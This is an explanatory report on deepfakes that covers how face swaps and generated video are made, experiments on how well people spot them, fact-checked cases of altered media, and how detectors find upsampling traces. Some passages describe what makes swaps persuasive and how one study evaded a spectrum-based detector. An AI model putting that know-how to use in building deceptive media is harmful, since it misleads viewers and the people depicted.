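A's picture → shared encoder → A's decoder → A's picture rebuilt

B's picture → shared encoder → B's decoder → B's picture rebuilt

B's decoder only rebuilds B, so it can learn B's permanent features, such as the shape of the nose. The encoder encodes both people in the same kind of numbers, so these numbers tend to represent pose, expression and lighting, which change from picture to picture.

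After training, the software sends A's picture to the other decoder:

A's picture → shared encoder → B's decoder → B's face with A's expression

Suppose A frowns and looks left in one frame. The shared encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and B's decoder has learned to turn similar numbers into a picture of B frowning and looking left. If each person had a separate encoder, B's decoder might turn the numbers for A's frown into a different expression.

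The separation is imperfect, so some of A's features can carry over into the new face, which then looks like a mixture of the two people. B's decoder also can't reliably produce what its training pictures lacked. If none of them show B from the side, a profile view will probably come out wrong.

Many later systems use a general-purpose network instead of training one for each pair of people. The network takes B's appearance from one or a few photographs and applies it to A's pose and expression.

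### From single frames to a finished video

The network handles only a small, upright crop of the face, so other software has to cut out this crop and put the new face back. Each stage can leave its own errors:

| Stage | What the software does | Error it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Locates the face in each frame | A's own face flashes up when a hand or a sharp turn hides part of it |
| Align | Rotates and scales the face to a standard position | The face looks warped or trembles from frame to frame |
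| Replace | Makes B's face with A's expression | Blurred teeth, a weak expression, or a face that fails at unusual angles |
| Blend | Puts the new face into the frame and softens its edge | A visible border, doubled eyebrows, or a face that covers a passing hand |
| Colour-match | Adjusts the new face to the surrounding skin and light | A patch that differs from the neck, or changes of tone as the light changes |

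A swapped face can look convincing in any single frame and still fail in motion, because it has to stay consistent from one frame to the next. In their review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) add that the final smoothing and re-encoding can hide visible faults while leaving subtler ones, such as unusual compression patterns. Detection software can look for these subtler faults even when viewers can't see them.

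### Lip-synchronisation, reenactment and generated video

Three other methods also produce false videos of people, and they differ in how much of the picture they replace:

| Method | What the software makes | What may be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | B's face, with A's expression | A's body and voice, the setting and the camera movement |
| Lip-synchronisation | A mouth that matches new speech | The rest of the face, the body and the setting |
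| Reenactment | Movements for one person's face, copied from another person | The first person's appearance, sometimes from a single photograph |
| Text-to-video | Every frame, sometimes with sound | Nothing, except any reference material the user supplies |

A face swap changes who appears to be in the video. Lip-synchronisation keeps the person but changes what they appear to say, and reenactment can make a still portrait nod, blink and talk. Forgers can combine these methods, and *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists a system that does face swapping and lip-synchronisation in real time.

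The largest change in 2025 and 2026 was in fully generated video. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates matching speech and sound effects along with the picture. OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in September and let people appear in generated scenes after recording a short video of themselves. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, from February 2026, accepts pictures, video clips and sound as references alongside text.

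Gazis and colleagues describe the spread of text-to-video as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. A forger no longer needs a suitable recording to alter, and the video, like a generated portrait, has no seam or original to find. But the software has to generate everything that a face swap takes from real footage, so mistakes can appear anywhere in the picture, such as a background object that changes shape.

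### Why a swap is persuasive

In early 2025 a US judge sent researchers at Northwestern University a real video of himself chopping wood and asked them to make a deepfake from it. They replaced his face with those of two people who had agreed to take part. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, report that both human observers and detection software had difficulty recognising the results as fake. The camera moved and zoomed, the face was often small, and the judge's movements partly hid it as he brought down the axe.

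Almost everything in a face-swapped video was really filmed, so a viewer who checks how a log splits under an axe, how a shadow follows the body, or how the handheld camera shakes will find nothing wrong. The lips can also match the sound, because the new face copies the mouth movements of the person who spoke.

In a face-swapped video, the only false part is the face, which may fill a small area of the frame. Postiglione and colleagues found that people judged about 67% of videos correctly when the face was small and 87% when it was large. Those videos came from DF40, a test collection made from YouTube footage. The link between face size and accuracy was weaker in a second set of videos, which volunteers had recorded at home.

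The voice still belongs to A unless the forger replaces it too, so it can give the swap away, but only to viewers who know how B sounds. A good synthetic voice can remove a clue that a human impressionist leaves. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, which used fabricated speeches by US presidents, participants recognised 83% of the fakes in which a voice actor imitated the president, but only 72% of those with computer-generated speech.

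### Warnings and payment in an early experiment

The best-known early experiments used clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2019–2020 contest for detection software. Its organisers filmed 960 consenting people and made more than 100,000 fakes from the recordings. Most show unknown people saying uncontroversial things, so viewers can't rely on what they know about the speaker.

In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) showed 210 people 16 of these clips, each about ten seconds long. Every clip had a genuine and a fake version, and participants saw only one version of each. They knew that each video had a 50% chance of being fake, and they could replay it as often as they liked.

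The participants were right 57.6% of the time, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.48. They answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, accepting about 75% of the genuine videos but catching only about 40% of the fakes. Fourteen of them called every video authentic.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people would do better if they cared more about the answer. One group first read a warning about the harm deepfakes can cause. Another could win £3 if their answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. The average scores were almost identical:

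| Group | People | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning or payment | 74 | 9.1 |
| Warning | 64 | 9.3 |
| Payment | 72 | 9.2 |

More than three quarters of participants in every group rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, so there was little room for a warning or a prize to increase it. The experiment shows that motivated viewers can still fail to spot deepfakes, but not how a warning would affect someone who wasn't paying attention. The warning also described the dangers of deepfakes, which may not help anyone recognise one.

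People greatly overestimated their accuracy. On average, they put their chance of being right at between 73% and 83%, depending on the video, while their actual accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%. They also overestimated their total score, even though they could earn money for estimating it accurately.

The clips came from a set of 3,000 that were especially difficult for detection software, but they may not have been equally difficult for people. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared people with two detectors on 120 videos from the same contest, and found that some fakes that were hard for the software were very easy for people to spot.

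### Individuals, crowds and a model's prediction

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, using 50 clips chosen at random from the contest's final test set. The 304 people they recruited were right 66% of the time. They recognised 57% of the fakes and 75% of the genuine videos, with undecided answers counted as wrong. Another 9,188 people who found the study's website on their own averaged 69%.

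A flickering face raised the recruited participants' accuracy by 24 percentage points, so faults between frames were a strong clue. Turning the video upside down, covering the eyes or splitting the face into misaligned halves lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points, so people seem to rely partly on seeing the face as a whole, as they usually do. The participants didn't improve with practice, perhaps because they received no clear feedback, but they did become slightly more likely to call any video fake.

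Combining many people's answers worked better than relying on one person. Groh and colleagues averaged the confidence ratings for each video and took the result as the crowd's verdict:

| Who judged the 50 videos | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual recruited participants | 66% |
| Crowd of recruited participants | 76% |
| Crowd of website visitors | 80% |
| Crowd of visitors who had judged at least ten videos | 86% |
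| The program that won the contest | 80% |

Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share. The winning program had scored only 65% on the contest's full test set of 4,000 videos, so its 80% partly depends on which 50 clips the researchers happened to draw.

After answering, each participant saw the program's estimate of how likely the video was to be fake and could change their answer. The recruited participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on the 40 videos that the program had judged correctly, but fell by about 3 points on the ten where the program was wrong or undecided.

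A confident mistake by the program could mislead viewers much more. Groh and colleagues also included a deepfake of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, which the program gave only a 2% chance of being fake. Viewers answered correctly 56% of the time before seeing this estimate and only 34% afterwards. For a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, the share fell from 70% to 55%. The program may have failed because it had learned to detect face swaps, while these videos used lip-synchronisation. Unlike the program, viewers could also consider whether either leader would speak English or say such things.

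### The average of 56 papers

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The 95% confidence interval in the table is the range of averages that fits the data reasonably well.

| Medium | Results combined | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
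| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people were not significantly better than chance. The intervals also overlap too much to show whether fake video is easier to recognise than fake images or sound.

A separate calculation based on odds gave lower figures, 39% overall and 40% for video. The video figure matches the share of fakes that Köbis and colleagues' participants caught, so these figures may mainly reflect how people judge fakes and leave out their correct answers on genuine material.

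Average accuracy can be near chance even when some fakes are easy to spot, because the average combines easy videos with nearly impossible ones. The papers also covered different fakes, viewers and tasks. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, likewise found that accuracy varied widely and that differences in how researchers measured it made the results hard to compare.

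### Viewers who aren't looking for fakes

*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) tested people without telling them to look for deepfakes and found they were 51% accurate. Groh and colleagues reported 66% for people who knew what to look for, but the experiments differed in other ways, so the warning may not account for all 15 points. People who already knew what a deepfake was did slightly better than those who didn't, but both groups were close to chance.

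*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* also found that, without a warning, people whose videos included a deepfake were no more likely to notice anything unusual than people who saw only genuine videos. Among those warned that at least one of five videos was fake, 21.6% selected only the fake, barely more than the 20% expected from choosing one video at random.

### Newer experiments

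Recent studies may still use older fakes. In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues tested 1,901 students with 70 clips from the same contest of 2019 and 2020. The students were right 63% of the time and caught half of the fakes. This falls between the scores from 2021, so it doesn't suggest that people have become much better at recognising these older deepfakes. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (November 2026) also took its main set of 40 clips from an older collection, FakeAVCeleb.

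Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that a separate group of students could not tell StyleGAN2 portraits from photographs, and suggest that movement helps people recognise fakes in video. This is plausible because movement exposes flicker and warping. But the portraits and videos were made with different methods, so the quality of the fakes could also explain the difference.

Postiglione and colleagues tested people on newer videos, showing 100 people videos from DF40 and another 100 the home recordings, in which volunteers drank coffee, opened cupboards or walked around a room. The researchers had used five publicly available systems to swap faces in half of the home recordings, to imitate what someone without special skills could make. Each participant judged 60 videos. Participants were right 74% of the time on DF40 and 78% on the home recordings.

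These scores are much higher than those in *Fooled twice*, even though the fakes are newer. As with still pictures, a forger who picks the best of many attempts would probably deceive more people. Postiglione and colleagues also warn that fakes made by visual-effects professionals or newer generators, including diffusion models, may be harder to recognise. Their results therefore don't show how well people would recognise a carefully finished swap or a video that is entirely generated.

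Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognised 72% of deepfakes and 79% of genuine videos, and were equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker was really the person named. They were right 81% of the time overall and 73% on fakes. Viewers who know the named person can compare the face and voice with what they remember.

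The table includes the experiments that give separate results for fake and genuine videos. The values of d′ and response bias (c) are estimates from the percentages, except those for Köbis and colleagues, who published their own.

| Experiment | Fakes recognised | Genuine videos accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | 40% | 75% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Groh and colleagues, recruited participants | 57% | 75% | 0.9 | +0.2 |
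| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 50% | 75% | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | 73% | 88% | 1.8 | +0.3 |

Viewers leaned towards answering "real" in all five experiments. They correctly identified a similar share of genuine videos in most experiments, but the share of fakes they recognised ranged from 40% to 73%. Accuracy therefore varied mostly because of how many fakes they caught.

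In Postiglione and colleagues' experiments, viewers' age, familiarity with deepfakes and confidence beforehand made no significant difference to their accuracy. Age did make a difference in some tests with still portraits. Viewers were noticeably more confident about a particular video when they judged it correctly than when they got it wrong.

Groups again did much better than individuals. Postiglione and colleagues combined the ratings for each video, giving more weight to people who did well on the other videos. Accuracy rose from 74% to 89% on DF40 and from 78% to 93% on the home recordings. When the groups were confidently wrong, they had usually mistaken a deepfake for a real video. Only six people on average saw each video, because 100 people each judged 60 videos from a pool of 1,000. A newsroom could ask six colleagues to judge a video independently, although it would rarely know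 from past tests whose opinion deserved more weight.

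## Are deepfakes harder to spot than traditional manipulation?

A picture generated from scratch by a network is usually harder to expose than an edited photograph, because investigators have no original to compare it with. It is less clear whether generated pictures are also harder to spot by eye. People do badly with both kinds, and their scores vary more between sets of generated pictures than between generated and edited pictures in general.

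### No original and no seam

Investigators often expose an edited photograph by finding the original. Dufour and colleagues found that fact checks of altered or synthetic pictures included an original less often in 2023, when AI-generated pictures became common. The researchers think the two trends may be connected.

If someone running a false profile steals a stranger's portrait, a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, may lead back to the stranger. A newly generated face has no earlier copies to find. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the likely reason that disinformation campaigns started using generated faces. In late 2019, for example, Facebook removed a network of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups that used such portraits and had spent over $9 million on advertisements promoting Donald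 Trump.

A generated picture also has no seam for an analyst to find, because one process produces the face, the collar and the wall behind them. Their texture and light therefore tend to match. The network can still get a shadow wrong, but people are poor at noticing wrong shadows in any picture.

Deepfakes are also harder to catch because one person can generate hundreds of portraits and keep the best, whereas a convincing composite takes a skilled retoucher some time. Wu and colleagues add that cheap, fast services let users experiment repeatedly, and that users can correct a visible fault by asking for a change to that part alone. If viewers recognise each fake 75% of the time, the chance that they recognise all of a forger's ten fakes is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so at least one will probably get through.

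That calculation treats the ten fakes as independent, but pictures from one generator often share faults. StyleGAN2 puts the eyes, nose and mouth in nearly the same place in every portrait, because Nvidia aligned the faces in the training photographs. Investigators have exposed groups of fake accounts by overlaying their profile pictures, as Ricker and colleagues describe, but this doesn't work if the portraits have been cropped.

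### What fact-checkers relied on

A face swap or a local edit does have an original, which may still be online. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact checks by the British charity Full Fact, reports that deepfakes of real people are often easy to refute because fact-checkers can find the video the forger used. Audio-only fakes are harder to refute. Experts often can't reach a firm conclusion about them, and the voice may belong to a human impersonator.

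The study covers 112 fact checks, published between January 2025 and March 2026, of material that AI had made or might have made. Most relied on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Fact checks, out of 112 |
|---|---|
| Visible or audible glitches | 68 |
| Conflict with known facts | 63 |
| No credible reports of the supposed event | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| Watermarks, visible or hidden | 36 |
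| Statement from a person or company involved | 32 |
| Expert analysis | 19 |

A generated picture can still be checked, although the lack of an original to compare it with is a disadvantage. One picture could be identified as fake because it showed an Iranian soldier with three hands. Another showed Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in US custody, but his clothes didn't match those in verified photographs.

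Proving that AI made something is harder than proving that it is false. Only 33 of the 112 fact checks stated without reservation that AI was involved, and another 13 called it almost certain. Full Fact drops some investigations that reach no conclusion, so the fakes that are hardest to identify are probably missing from these figures.

### Comparing the experiments

The experiments in earlier sections tested how well people judge pictures and videos by eye. The table gives the lowest and highest sensitivity (d′) for each kind, among viewers who knew some of the material was fake.

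| What people judged | Lowest d′ | Highest d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday and other photographs, edited without AI | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Portraits warped in Photoshop | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Generated faces | −0.50 | 2.1 |
| Deepfake videos, mostly face swaps | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The ranges overlap, so knowing only that AI made a fake is little help in judging how hard it is to recognise. Both the best and the worst results came from generated faces.

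The negative values, which reflect hyperrealism, are the best experimental support for the claim that deepfakes are harder to spot. None of these tests with edited pictures had a comparable result. But the negative values come mainly from White faces generated by StyleGAN2 and the hand-adjusted DALL·E portraits.

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) found that people's ability to spot generated faces depended heavily on which GAN made them. People correctly identified as generated 94% of the faces from ProGAN and 90% of those from StarGANv2, but only 25% of those from StyleGAN2. They judged almost two thirds of the real photographs to be real, so d′ was roughly 1.9 for ProGAN and −0.3 for StyleGAN2. A researcher who tested only one of these GANs could have concluded that generated faces are easy to spot or nearly impossible to spot, depending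 on the GAN.

People also had different tasks in the tests of edited and generated pictures. Those judging edits had to decide whether someone had altered a photograph, often only in a small part, while those judging generated faces had to decide whether the picture was a photograph at all, and could use any part of it. The difficulty also depended on how much the researchers changed in the edited pictures, and on which generator made the others and whether anyone had discarded its failures. Any of these differences could explain a gap between scores on the two kinds of test.

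### Tests that include both kinds

Few experiments have shown the same viewers both deep-learning fakes and fakes made by other means. One that did is from Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*. They showed 143 people, mostly computer science students, 60 stills each from genuine and manipulated videos, for two, four or six seconds. Half the stills were genuine. The fakes came from three programs:

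| Program | Method | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| FaceSwap | 3D computer graphics | The whole face |
| Face2Face | 3D computer graphics | The expression |
| DeepFakes | Deep learning | The whole face |

Pictures made with Face2Face were the hardest to recognise as fake, although the program used no deep learning. Rössler and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change, since changing a face's expression leaves subtler traces than replacing the face. The result doesn't isolate the effect of deep learning, because Face2Face differed from DeepFakes in both its method and what it changed. The face swaps also date from 2019, and stills can't show the flicker that often reveals a swapped video.

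People were also less accurate when the material was compressed. They were right 72% of the time with uncompressed material but 61% with heavily compressed material. Heavy compression can therefore make both graphics-based fakes and deepfakes harder to spot.

More recent evidence suggests that small changes to real photographs are hard to notice whether or not AI made them. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged real photographs and photographs with local AI edits, one at a time and without a time limit. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real pictures and 63.8% of the edited ones, a sensitivity of 0.92. That is close to the 0.87 for the older forgeries that Schetinger and colleagues used, though the pictures and participants were different.

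AI editing tools can leave faint changes outside the area the user wanted to edit. When the researchers restored the original pixels there, people recognised only 56.2% of the edits, and d′ fell to 0.73. These background changes seem to have helped people notice that something was wrong, even though the researchers had considered them imperceptible. Players of Microsoft's quiz missed AI local edits more than half the time.

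The closest thing to a direct comparison outside the laboratory comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) measured how long posts circulated before someone wrote the first note. The median was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 8.5 hours for edited ones. For videos, it was 11.3 hours for AI-generated ones and 9.8 hours for edited ones.

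The delay might mean that AI-generated material is harder to notice, or that volunteers feel less urgency about it. Once someone had written a note, raters were more likely to agree about AI-generated videos (36% of posts) than about edited ones (30%). For images there was no difference. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible faults and the results of AI tools may give raters clearer evidence. The data include only posts that somebody flagged, so we can't tell from them how many fakes of either kind went unnoticed.

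### The slowed Pelosi video

Traditional techniques can also produce fakes that have no seam or no available original. In May 2019, social media users shared a video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words. Someone had slowed a genuine recording of a speech to about 75% of its original speed.

Slowing a recording that much normally lowers the voice by about five semitones, which would have sounded strange. The voice in the video had a fairly normal pitch, so the editor had apparently raised it back. The change affected every frame and the whole soundtrack, so no region differed from the rest. The face was Pelosi's own, and the lips still matched the words.

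Viewers who looked for the usual signs of a face swap would have found none. Journalists exposed the video by comparing it with the original speech, which was available online.

### A hotel in the wrong country

Dufour and colleagues give the example of a picture of Marina Bay Sands, a resort in Singapore, that people shared as the "Tower One Hotel" in Nakuru, Kenya. Analyzing an image's pixels doesn't expose a false caption, and correctly finding that a camera took the photograph might even make the caption more believable.

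The same picture is easy to check by other means. Anyone who knows Singapore might recognise the resort, and a reverse image search, which may take less than a minute, can find earlier copies with the correct location. How hard the deception is to spot therefore depends on what a person can do besides examine the pixels, which alone give no sign of it.

### The Princess of Wales's family photograph

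On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was her first official portrait since abdominal surgery in January, and people were already speculating about her health. Within hours, several news agencies withdrew the picture. The Associated Press pointed to a misalignment at Princess Charlotte's left hand. The next day the Princess apologised and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing.

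This was traditional manipulation, and it left visible errors that people found quickly once they looked closely. But the palace did not publish the original, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly what she had changed. Some people online guessed that AI had generated the picture. A misplaced sleeve can come from either a clumsy edit or a faulty generator, so a visible error can justify doubting a picture without showing how someone made it.

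### The altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, US authorities arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. At 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression. At 10:54, the White House posted a version in which she was crying.

*White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, ruled out the possibility that the two pictures were taken moments apart. A badge worn by the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights shining through a curtain were in the same positions in both. The next day, Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026).

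The evidence that AI made the change is weaker. Google's image tools add an invisible watermark called SynthID, and The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that a first check indicated editing with Google's AI. A later check indicated that the same picture was authentic, and Google did not explain the discrepancy. The comparison with Noem's photograph still proved that the picture had been altered, whichever tool the White House used.

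White House officials defended the post as a meme. According to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the post's purpose seemed more ambiguous than that of the administration's earlier cartoonish pictures. Unlike a cartoon, the altered photograph looked like a record of the arrest, and almost all of the image was genuine.

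A skilled retoucher could have added the tears by hand, and viewers without the original would have had much the same trouble spotting the edit. Investigators could refute this picture, the hotel caption and the Pelosi video because earlier versions or copies existed. A fully generated picture of an arrest that never happened would have had no original for them to find.

### How often each kind circulates

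Until early 2023, AI-generated images were a tiny share of the altered and synthetic pictures in the fact checks Dufour and colleagues studied. By November of that year they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits, but pictures presented in a false context were still more common than all altered and synthetic pictures combined.

Chrysidis and colleagues provide newer figures from Community Notes, covering January 2021 to January 2026. They sorted 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries, each pairing a post with a note about it:

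| Kind | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine material with a false caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

The researchers used keywords and an AI model to assign the labels, which matched their own judgement in 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the category. The table averages several years, and notes about AI-generated material increased fastest towards the end of that period, so the recent share of such material is probably higher than the table shows. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of posts with the most likes, replies and reposts as among all image posts. Edited images were about equally common in both groups.

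Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that confirmed or suspected AI material also grew as a share of Full Fact's fact checks, from 8% a year earlier to 24% between January 2025 and March 2026. Part of this increase could reflect what fact-checkers chose to investigate.

All these figures are based on material that somebody already considered misleading. Ricker and colleagues instead examined ordinary profile pictures on Twitter, now X. They collected 14,989,385 pictures from accounts that posted between 7 and 15 March 2023, and their software identified 7,723 of them (0.052%) as generated.

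The researchers estimate that 1.4% of the flagged pictures were actually real and that the software missed about 3% of the fakes it was designed to find. They designed it for StyleGAN2 portraits from one popular website, so it could have missed faces from other generators. The total also includes logos, pets and other pictures without a face, so the percentage is lower than it would be for portraits alone. Many of the accounts with generated faces were new and had few followers, and some had coordinated to post spam or political messages.

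Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert who co-wrote the early StyleGAN2 study with Nightingale, gives a much higher figure. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported in October 2026 that he estimates half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. This is an estimate rather than a count, and "fake" can cover more than deepfakes.

The other figures can't confirm or refute the estimate, because none of them comes from a random sample of what people view. Even if the estimate is right, fakes could be a small share of all pictures, since a few very popular fakes can account for much of what people see. The estimate doesn't mean that any given portrait has a 50% chance of being fake.

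## How do deepfake detectors work?

Most deepfake detectors are classifiers, neural networks that score how likely a picture is to be fake. Developers usually train them on many pictures labelled "real" or "fake" rather than programming them to check teeth or shadows. During training, the network picks up whatever differences help to tell the two apart. The discriminator in a GAN works the same way, but it only has to recognise one generator's pictures, while a useful detector must also recognise pictures from generators its developers have never seen.

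### Training and thresholds

During training, a program compares the network's score for each picture with the label and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is log loss:

loss for a fake = −log(score)

loss for a genuine picture = −log(1 − score)

A fake with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one with 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. A detector that gives every picture a score of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, a useful baseline.

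Detectors for face swaps usually crop the picture to the face first, because the rest of the frame is genuine. On lightly compressed video, the best network Rössler and colleagues tested was right 97.5% of the time with cropped faces but only 80.6% with whole frames. A detector must also give the whole video a single score. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) sample 32 frames, use the highest face score for any frame that shows several faces, and average the frame scores.

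Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and the software flags everything that scores above it.

### Traces of enlargement

Many image generators, including StyleGAN, enlarge a small grid of numbers in stages. One common way to double a grid's size is to insert zeros between its numbers and then apply a filter that fills the gaps using the neighbouring values. A grid's spectrum shows how strongly its values vary at each frequency, from slow changes to rapid ones. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) proves that inserting the zeros repeats this spectrum.

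The discrete Fourier transform of the row 4, 2, 0, 2 gives the spectrum 8, 4, 0, 4. Inserting a zero after each number in the row gives 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, whose spectrum is the original repeated twice: 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4. It repeats because the inserted zeros add nothing to the transform, and moving four places along the new spectrum rotates each remaining term by a whole number of turns, which leaves it unchanged.

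The filter should then remove the extra copy, but simple filters remove only part of it. A row of eight pixel values has five distinct frequencies, numbered 0 to 4. Frequency 0 is the sum of the row, and frequency 4 is the fastest possible alternation, from one pixel to the next.

| Method | New row | Strength at frequencies 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert zeros | 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 8, 4, 0, 4, 8 |
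| Repeat each number | 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 16, 7.4, 0, 3.1, 0 |
| Insert averages | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 16, 6.8, 0, 1.2, 0 |

Repeating each number removes the copy at frequency 4 but leaves part of the one at frequency 3, and averaging leaves less of it. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) found the same tendency in real networks, where more elaborate enlargement methods left weaker traces. Many GANs learn the filter during training, and they may not learn one that removes the copies. A very strong filter would also blur the picture.

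The leftover copies can appear as a faint checkerboard in the finished picture, or as bright spots in its spectrum. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a detector on spectra instead of pixels. After training only on pictures of horses, it averaged 92.9% accuracy across 14 kinds of picture, compared with 81.2% for a detector that used pixels. They also passed genuine horse pictures through a GAN-like network that reproduced them almost exactly, and used the results as fakes. A detector trained on these averaged 94.0%, although its training included no fakes from the GAN used in the test.

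Compression and resizing can damage these fine patterns, and a developer can avoid some of them. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) changed only the last enlargement step of several GANs. This was usually enough to remove an excess of high frequencies that had marked the images as generated, and to evade a detector that relied on it.

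### From one GAN to other generators

Earlier researchers had found that a detector trained on images from one GAN often failed on images from another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got much better results with an ordinary image classifier in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). They trained the classifier on 720,000 pictures of 20 kinds of object and scene, half of them real and half from one GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on 11 generators.

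The researchers randomly blurred and compressed many of the training pictures so that the network couldn't rely only on traces that such changes destroy. This raised average precision from 67% to 98% on fakes from one GAN, GauGAN, and from 72% to 88% on fakes from another, BigGAN. Average precision, like AUC, measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine pictures, without using a threshold. Chance is 50% in these tests. The method also scored 99% on StyleGAN2, which came out after the main experiments.

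However, a detector that ranks pictures well by how likely they are to be fake can still misclassify many of them. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, retested the detector with a threshold chosen on ProGAN's pictures. Its accuracy on StyleGAN was only 69%, although its average precision was about 98%. The best threshold for StyleGAN would have raised accuracy to 93%, but someone checking an unknown picture can't know which threshold to use.

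A better threshold gave much less help with newer kinds of generator. Accuracy on pictures from a latent diffusion model rose only from 51% to 63%. At the original threshold, the detector accepted nearly everything from the newer generators as real:

| Source of the fakes | Genuine pictures accepted | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion model | 99.6% | 3.1% |
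| Guided diffusion model | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL·E mini, an autoregressive model | 99.6% | 4.9% |

Ojha and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to recognise GAN fakes but little about photographs. It labelled any image without the GAN's traces "real", making that category what they call a sink class. A low score from such a detector therefore means only that it found no familiar sign of generation.

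They suspect that the traces were repeated patterns in the spectrum, which they found in pictures from some GANs but not from two diffusion models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found few such patterns in ProGAN's pictures, yet their detector still recognised those pictures perfectly after blurring and compression.

Traditional manipulation leaves different traces from image generation. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on faces warped in Photoshop, and it did no better than chance.

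### Features from large pretrained networks

Ojha and colleagues' solution was to use CLIP, an OpenAI network that had learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions but had not been trained to find fakes. CLIP converts each picture into a list of 768 numbers that reflect its content and some of its fine detail.

To check a picture, the program compares the picture's list of 768 numbers with those of labelled pictures, finds the most similar one and copies its label. Another version multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. In both versions CLIP stays unchanged, or "frozen".

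With ProGAN as the only source of labelled fakes, these methods were about 82% to 84% accurate on diffusion and autoregressive pictures, compared with 53% to 58% for versions of the older detector. When the researchers retrained all of CLIP to separate real from fake, it did slightly worse than the older detector, so the advantage depended on leaving CLIP frozen, not just on using a larger network.

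The method worked much better on some kinds of fakes than others. The version with weights scored 94% on a latent diffusion model's ordinary output, 74% when the model used classifier-free guidance, which makes images follow the text prompt more closely, and 67% on face swaps.

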